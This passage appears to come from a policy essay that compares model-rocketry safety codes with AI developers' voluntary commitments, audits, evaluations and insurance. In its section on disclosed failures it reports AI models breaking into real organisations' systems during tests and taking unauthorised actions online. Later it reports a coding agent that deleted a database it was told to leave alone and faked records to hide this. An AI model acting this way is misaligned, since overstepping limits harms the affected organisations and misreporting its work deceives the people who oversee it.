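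Amodei also makes the best case for voluntary action in the meantime. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Competition for scarce researchers could therefore spread a standard to firms that never signed it. He is describing his own company's influence, though, and Anthropic decided in February that it could not keep to its strictest standard alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

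### Federal bills and the fate of state law

Congress had passed no law on frontier developers by early December 2026, and some of the proposals would remove existing protections. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year.

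Those audits would be more frequent than the ones in Illinois and would apply nationwide. In exchange, the draft would probably suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including California's rule that a developer must follow its own framework. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

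The White House (2026) has proposed its own national framework, which would also override state AI laws and would create no new regulator. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in July. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thinks it could become the country's first comprehensive system for overseeing frontier AI. If Congress overrode state laws before setting up its own system, American developers would again be bound mainly by their own promises, at least outside Europe.

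## Audits of whether AI developers keep their promises

No regulator checks most of the joint AI promises, so academics, campaign groups and a few specialist evaluators do. They can usually see only what the companies publish. By the end of 2024, the average company that made promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024 had published evidence of keeping about half of them.

### Scores for the White House promises

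Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed: the first seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had let outside experts attack its models in search of flaws. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that the answer was yes.

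Two researchers answered every question separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Random answers would match about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements largely on the wording of the promises, which included "protecting children" without explaining what that required.

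OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, one point ahead of Anthropic. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
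| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for marking content is misleading. Half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark, but they still received full credit on all four questions, and those four points equal Apple's total score.

The study is inconsistent about Palantir's score for protecting model weights. Palantir scores zero in the text, for an average of 17% across the 16 companies, but gets full marks in the results table, for an average of 23%. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero on this promise, which is meant to stop thieves from copying powerful models.

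A company that scored zero may still have had adequate security, because only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. But at least one company earned credit on each of the three questions about model weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. They were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws as proof that it had kept a promise, but they gave it no point because it did not say that the rewards covered its AI systems.

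The scores can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. Every company in the study had signed, so there were no non-signatories to compare them with, and nobody scored the companies before they signed. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would earn the same point as one that started because of its promise.

The closest available comparison is between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. But the Forum admits only companies that already have safety guidelines, and its members are among the richest in the industry. Companies also earned a point on one of the 30 questions largely for belonging to the Forum, though this explains only about three of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

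Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those in the second, by 69% to 45%. Six of the seven early signatories were the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, though one company is weak evidence.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the 16 original signatories had a deadline for publishing a safety framework. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to a press release from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group (EIN Presswire, 2025). The group found that most of the 16 had failed to keep some part of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among them.

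METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, keeps a simpler record of who has published anything. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original 16:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI
- **Draft only:** xAI
- **Not listed:** IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

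Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 companies, had published frameworks too. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, about six months late if the draft doesn't count. Meta is on METR's list even though the Midas Project faulted it, because a company can publish a framework that omits part of what it promised.

At least one company missed the deadline by more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence gathered until 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also told Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have an unpublished framework.

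Neither set of promises gave anyone the power to fine or expel a company that broke them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House did not create a way to monitor its signatories. The last listed update to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' web page for the Seoul commitments is from 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so the page could not have recorded which companies missed it. A government may still have complained to a company in private.

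The public criticism of Z.ai, Mistral and xAI described here comes from two nonprofits that cannot punish anyone. In the Midas Project's release, Jimmy Pham argues that governments and civil society must stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they fail to keep. The chemical industry had the same problem when its Responsible Care program improved the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution.

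### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades were based on 37 indicators, but each expert decided how much weight to give them. The institute publishes only the average grades, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

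No company did better than a C+. The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0:

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Yes |
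| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Yes |

The seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments have an average score of 1.45, more than twice the 0.67 average of the two that did not. The four highest-scoring signatories account for the whole difference, since the other three average 0.62, slightly below the non-signatories. The index also counts signing as one of its indicators, which gives signatories a small advantage regardless of what they do afterwards.

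The fairest comparison is probably between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Both are Chinese, so they face similar laws at home, and neither has published a framework. Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by 0.01. One pair of companies is too little evidence to settle the matter, but there is no sign here that signing made Z.ai more careful.

The experts also found problems in companies that had published frameworks. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so its thresholds had little practical effect. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether anyone could stop a release without top executives' agreement. Checking only whether a framework exists would miss both problems.

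A developer can also pass such a check by weakening its promise and keeping the weaker version. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

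Even a high grade would not mean that a company's models were safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how individual models perform, because they mix technical testing with factors such as governance and openness. Companies also get credit for actions only distantly related to safety practice, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

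### What METR found at Anthropic

An evaluator can learn much more when a company shares its internal records. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the benefits and limits of such access.

The first review covered Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR (2026) found that the section on the risk of a catastrophe from models that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and in May METR published its original criticism with an updated review that took those changes into account. The outside review therefore improved the report, but only after the first version was public.

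The second report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public could read in it that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt the public wording did not convey. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

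In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For nearly 12 weeks before the review was published, the public had only Anthropic's more reassuring account.

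The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public statement could therefore have been right, but the company was wrong to sound surer than it was, at the point where its own policy made the answer important.

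Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal measurements and interviews with its researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered.

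Anthropic accepted most of the findings and defended the redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions later that month. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

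That reason may be genuine, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide bad news could give the same reason. An outsider can't tell which is the case, though a regulator with the right to read the full report in confidence could.

The terms of a review also depend on what the company will accept. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. If a company did use such a veto, the public might never know that there had been a review.

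### Failures that developers disclosed themselves

After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which the company's models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

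Without that search, probably nobody would have known about the incidents. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The company that built the tests had not known about the open connection either. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before.

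An ordinary outside audit would probably have missed them too. The three incidents involved six test runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic searched. If an auditor had read 1,000 of those runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

Even Anthropic's own search was incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, its staff found more runs with internet access. One of these was a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

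In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September it published a fuller, harsher assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misbehaviour.

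The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows the weakness of self-assessment. The company gave the milder explanation after investigating for only a week, and outsiders lacked the records needed to challenge it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with broad access to records and staff. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend.

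An outside tester that runs its own experiments can find problems without relying on the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

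*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes another admission in the company's August report, an 11-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it led the company to take a less favourable view of its past protection against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but was impressed by how much the company revealed voluntarily, though his approval depended on it not leaving out the worst.

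The Future of Life Institute's safety index did not take these disclosed incidents into account. Anthropic's models had entered real systems in January and April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but neither Anthropic nor the experts knew this when the experts gave it the highest overall grade. The grade may still have been a fair judgement of Anthropic's documents and procedures compared with those of its rivals.

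Ranking developers by the number of failures they disclose would be no better. Anthropic found its incidents because it kept the records and searched them, and it then published the results. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, or may never have looked for them.

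## Where the comparison between rocketry and AI holds and where it fails

The safety code binds people who fly rockets, while motor makers have to pass separate tests. AI developers resemble the motor makers more than the fliers. The safety code may therefore be the wrong part of rocketry for them to copy, even though it is the part that looks most like their voluntary commitments.

### The developer as motor maker

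A frontier developer trains a model and then lets millions of strangers use it, much as Estes sold motors to fliers it would never meet. The developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, corresponds to the printed safety code in a rocket kit.

If that is right, the NAR's code is a precedent for rules about using AI, and motor testing is the precedent for rules about building it. Motor makers don't certify their own products. Independent volunteers test them, and some states, such as New Jersey, ban the sale of uncertified motors. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework, tests its own model and then decides whether to release it has a freedom that motor makers such as Estes lack.

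The original comparison still partly holds, because a developer also operates the models it makes, running them for months in training and tests before any customer sees them. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them. Connecting a test to the internet by mistake is a lapse of conduct, like launching a rocket in high wind, and a code of conduct could address it.

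Motor testing also transfers imperfectly to AI. AI is easier to test in one respect, because every copy of a model is identical, whereas a small sample of motors can miss a rare fault. But a motor has a single function, and testers can measure its thrust and delay. Nobody can list everything people will ask a model to do, and Anthropic's checks before release missed the recklessness that its models later showed. A flaw that testing misses is also in every copy. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, that a defect at one large developer could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

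A usage policy can be much stronger than a safety code packed in a rocket kit, because a developer can see what people ask its model to do, while Estes cannot watch a child launch a rocket. Trout and colleagues cite a case from November 2025, when Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its model Claude for espionage. The model had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work without human help, against dozens of targets, so Anthropic detected the misuse more than it prevented it. Even so, the NAR has never had a comparable way to catch a non-member breaking its code.

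### Keeping the hazard in a few places

Rocketry became safer when the most dangerous step, packing the propellant, moved from garages to a few factories. AI has three possible equivalents of the factory: the computing power that trains a model, its weights, and the servers through which people use it.

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can supply them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. It examines whether they could verify customers' identities, recognise what kind of work customers are running and measure how much computing power it uses. These checks would help to find large training runs. They would be less useful for controlling a model that already exists, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

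Access to a model through the developer's own servers is the closest match to a certified motor, and in some ways a better safeguard. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once. When Estes recalled about 80,000 rockets in 2007, it had to rely on customers hearing about the recall and acting on it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove that safeguard. Users can alter the model so that it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't recall it. A flier can tamper with a motor too, but he mostly endangers people nearby and can't make a million copies of the altered motor. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had the two lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, have both published open-weight models.

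Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can study such models properly and that nobody has to depend on a handful of companies. For models that could not do serious harm, this seems a good argument, and the drawbacks of containment would outweigh its benefits. But a developer has to judge the danger correctly before publishing, because it can't recall the weights afterward.

The factory-made motor also gave teenagers what they wanted, a rocket that went up, more cheaply and reliably than mixing fuel did, so most had no reason to keep making their own. A good hosted model could likewise draw ordinary users away from less safe alternatives. But somebody planning an attack wants the help that a safe model refuses, so a better safe model gives him no reason to switch.

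### How many developers a code could cover

On coverage, AI looks much more promising than rocketry. Under 1% of people who fly model rockets belong to the NAR. By contrast, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together have over 80% of the business market for access to models through developers' servers, according to Trout and colleagues. An AI body with a dozen members could cover nearly all frontier development, as INPO covers every nuclear operator in the United States. (The market figure leaves out models that businesses download and run themselves.)

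One nonparticipant matters more in AI than in rocketry. A careless flier who never joined the NAR endangers people near his launch site, while a developer outside an AI code could endanger people anywhere. Its model may also attract users whom other developers turn away.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are five developers, and for each there is a 1% chance per year that somebody uses its model to cause a catastrophe. Joining a code cuts a developer's figure to 0.1%. If four of the five join, the total yearly risk is roughly:

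- 5% without the code
- 1.4% with the code, if would-be attackers give up when a member refuses them
- 3.2% with the code, if half of them go to the fifth developer instead
- 5% with the code, if they all do.

Accidents do not shift from one company to another as deliberate misuse can. If a member stops its own models from escaping during tests, other developers' models do not become more likely to escape. Near-complete membership would therefore help a lot to prevent accidents, but it could do little to prevent deliberate misuse unless the last developer joined or was covered by a law.

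### What each industry gains from safety

Rocket makers had to persuade states to relax their fireworks laws before they could sell freely, so delays in changing the law hurt them. Such delays favour AI developers, because developing AI is legal unless a government restricts it.

Safety also cost the rocket makers little. A certified motor was a better product than a home-made one and was cheap to test. An AI developer that holds back a model for several months may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival.

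Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition encourages developers to prevent some kinds of accident but not others. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem wins business. Preventing a very rare catastrophe brings no such reward, so a company in a hurry will tend to put it off. As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

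The survey shows what researchers want but doesn't explain why companies fall short of it. The reports of rushed testing date from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause new general releases is a counterexample. But a company can pause more easily when it is ahead of its competitors than when it is behind.

The argument for self-regulation is stronger when it appeals to shared reputation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. AI companies could expect similar treatment after a disaster, which gives them a reason to police one another. Trout accepts this argument but expects free riders to weaken the incentive.

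### AI liability insurance in 2026

Insurance is probably the NAR's strongest means of getting members to follow the code, because a flier who breaks it loses coverage. Insurance could influence AI developers in the same way only if they needed it and insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

At present insurers mostly can't reward customers for using AI safely, because an insurer must first know that it is covering AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) sat in ordinary policies that never mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the insurance market Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported mature controls on autonomous agents.

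Many American insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. State regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the insurer Berkley's broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. In July, neither of the two specialists the magazine interviewed knew how many insurers were using the new forms.

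A flier can keep his NAR cover by following the code, but a company whose policy excludes AI has no cover for AI losses, however careful it is. The exclusion may make the company more cautious, since it now bears those losses itself, but it doesn't define safe practice.

Brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, wanted a more careful approach and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would prefer insurers to keep covering AI. But a colleague of Doyle's raised the practical concern that AI will often be one of several causes of a loss, and nobody will be able to separate it from the rest.

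British insurers seem more willing to name AI risk in their policies and charge for it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, following its competitor Beazley.

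The closest AI counterpart to the NAR's insurance is a standard called AIUC-1. It has 51 requirements, and outside testers attack each certified product every quarter (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). Customers of a certified product get insurance through Lloyd's against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, so an insurer pays if the standard is too weak. This improves on the NAR's arrangement in one way, because the testers look for problems before an accident and not only after a claim.

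But AIUC-1 is for companies that build products on frontier models, such as Lovable, whose software writes apps for people who can't program. It has no controls for the companies that make the models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from a failure in the underlying model, because one failure could produce too many claims at once. Three of the report's contributors, including Trout, work for the company that runs AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

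Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's broker, said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that make models. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says this is because insurers have little reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous.

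| | Amount |
|---|---|
| NAR liability cover for one incident | $5 million |
| Largest standalone AI policies, July 2026 | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover, October 2025 (disputed) | Up to $300 million |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53 | Over $1 billion |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Most that private insurers could cover for one company, by Trout's estimate | About $20 billion |
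| Health losses from COVID-19 in the United States | Over $10 trillion |

Rocketry is easy to insure because the worst plausible accident is small. The National Association of Rocketry lists a general limit of $6 million for the whole association. The pandemic figure is a rough guide to the damage if somebody used AI to make a dangerous pathogen, and no private insurer could pay that much. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) classifies some AI risks as privately uninsurable because the losses may be deliberate or may hit many customers at once. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

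OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. That would protect its finances but give no outsider a reason to inspect its work. Trout proposes that the law require the main developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. Because each would pay for the others' disasters, each would want to check the others' precautions. Nuclear operators have such a mutual, and federal law divides the cost of a nuclear accident between private insurers (about $500 million), the whole industry (about $13 billion) and the government.

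Trout acknowledges that insurers are not reliable regulators. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged paperwork in place of safety. Developers also may not buy catastrophe cover voluntarily. Rocketry clubs need insurance because landowners insist on it, but creating the same demand in AI would probably take a law.

### Who could refuse a launch

A landowner can keep a rocket club off his field, and this power also affects people who aren't members. Guests at a National Association of Rocketry (NAR) launch have to sign the NAR's *Notice and Liability Release for Fliers and Spectators* (2014), which protects the club and the landowner from claims. The Tripoli Rocketry Association warns its clubs that they can lose their launch site if they break federal aviation rules.

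Most AI developers need a cloud company's computers, much as rocketeers need a landowner's field, but a cloud company has less reason to turn away its best customer over a safety concern than a farmer has to turn away a rocketeer. The farmer has no stake in rocketry and loses nothing by refusing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in the developers that rent their machines, and they build AI models themselves.

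Large customers are better placed to make developers meet a safety standard. Stan describes Lovable's certification as a way to get past the staff who approve software purchases at big companies. If enough of those companies refused to buy from developers without an independent safety audit, even a developer that had not signed a voluntary standard would have to get one. But customers would mainly ask about risks to themselves. A bank cares more about whether a model will leak its data than whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

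AI has no real equivalent of the range safety officer. Companies have internal safety reviews, but executives can usually overrule them. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, which is more like a recall. California, New York and Illinois have not given any outsider the power to block a release. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could do the officer's job if the company or the law gave them that power.

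An AI safety officer would face harder decisions than a range safety officer, who can pull on a rocket's fins, check the motor against its weight and decide within a minute. If he wrongly refuses a launch, someone loses an afternoon of flying, but wrongly refusing to release an AI model could cost a company billions. A check just before release can also come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing, as in the break-ins of 2026. An AI safety officer would therefore need authority over training and testing as well.

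### Learning from failures

About one in 12 flights at organised launches fails, usually in full view and without hurting anyone. A rocket that dives into empty grass differs from one that hits a person only in where it lands. The NAR can therefore learn a good deal about the rare fatal accident by counting the harmless ones.

AI has plenty of small failures too, and some are useful in the same way. Trout and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that was told to change nothing but deleted a working database, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. An agent that ignored its instructions and hid the fact while running a power station would cause the same kind of accident on a much larger scale. Other failures are less informative. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, but that gave the airline no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a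 pathogen. Dangers of that kind may have no harmless version to count.

Unlike model rocket failures, AI failures don't happen in full view. Companies sometimes hide what they find because someone could use it to sue them. Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Such a system would give AI something closer to the NAR's flight records.

Without near misses to study, a developer may point to its clean record. The rule of three, which limits how much a record without disasters can prove, is unkind to this argument. Suppose developers have released 100 frontier models and none has caused a disaster. With 95% confidence, the risk per release is below:

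3 ÷ 100 = 3%

If the true risk were 3%, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 20 releases would be:

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Developers would need 30,000 releases without a disaster to bring the upper limit on the risk per release down to one in 10,000. Rocketry could reach such numbers because children fly model rockets millions of times a year.

A defender of the developers could argue for counting questions instead of releases, since people have asked AI models billions of questions, more than all the rocket flights in history. That is fair for everyday harms such as bad advice, because each conversation is a separate chance for something to go wrong. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a billion requests for recipes and homework help are hardly any evidence about what would happen if a skilled biologist asked for something dangerous, or if the model controlled something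 important.

The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the first model has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster and that the risk doubles with each release. The developer would have about a 90% chance of getting through the first ten releases safely, but the eleventh would carry a risk of about 10%. If the first ten went safely, the developer would have a perfect record, and reason to feel confident, just before its most dangerous release so far.

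### Rules for a hazard that keeps growing

A C motor has the same maximum power today as it did decades ago, and the code's weight limit has not changed since 1988. This stability let the NAR refine its rules slowly and use past flights as evidence about new ones.

AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. The NAR's 2005 safety study took about three years to reach the fire code for high-power rockets, which is quick for a fire code. In three years at the current pace, AI would go through nine doublings:

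2⁹ = 512

A model that could only do one-hour tasks at the start would have been replaced by one that could do 512-hour tasks, which is about three months of work at 40 hours a week.

Rule-writers can try to keep up with AI by revising their standards often. AIUC-1 is revised every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, probably goes about five years between revisions. Trout and colleagues concede that frequent revision makes a standard burdensome and hard to follow. A company that can revise its own promises quickly can also use that freedom to weaken them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

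High-power rocketry is the best precedent for a hazard that grows beyond what its rules were written to cover. After failing to suppress larger rockets, the NAR kept a simple code for small ones and wrote stricter rules for large ones. The stricter rules include a certificate, which the OSU Rocketry Team's *Member Resources* compares to a licence. The 2012 high-power code, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix B. High-Power Rocket Safety Codes*, limits the motors that members may possess as well as those they may fly.

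AI developers have started to do something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos too good at breaking into computers to release publicly. It gave early access to organisations that run critical infrastructure so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems first, while ordinary users kept the weaker models, as children kept C motors in rocketry. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025.

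Relying on this precedent has two problems. First, high-power fliers held their first big national launch in 1982 but did not get a national fire code until 1995, and an AI code that took 13 years would be out of date when it arrived. Second, a motor's letter comes from a simple measurement of thrust, but a developer may discover what its model can do only after training it, and users may discover more once they connect it to new tools.

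### The voluntary code as a draft for law

The rocketry precedent supports voluntary AI standards most strongly if they are meant to become law. The NAR tested its rules for about ten years on people who had agreed to follow them, and then it and the fire officials produced a code that states could impose on everyone.

Electrical safety followed the same path on a larger scale. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Its standards were voluntary, but Trout and colleagues describe how legally binding codes came to rely on them. Many of those codes came from the National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also created and which later wrote the rules for model rockets. The process could be fast. In 1995 the laboratory studied a device that cuts the power when faulty wiring sparks. It had a standard for the device by late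 1996, and the national electrical code required the device in 1999.

AI has already moved from voluntary standards to law faster than rocketry did. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and California's law requiring large developers to publish and follow one took effect less than two and a half years later. Legislators could require frameworks because several companies had already written them. A voluntary standard can also show which rules are impractical before anyone is fined for breaking them.

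The objection is that California copied the form of the frameworks and left the contents to the companies. The NAR's 1970 code set maximum weights and a minimum distance from the launcher, which a fire marshal could check with a scale and a tape measure. Most AI frameworks have little that an official could check so easily.

Rocketry avoided much of this problem because its makers and fliers share the committee that writes the fire code with fire officials, testing laboratories and insurers, who all have reasons to want enforceable rules. An AI standard that developers drafted with a similar group, and that outside testers had already used to fail a few models, would be much more useful for legislators to copy than a list of promises.
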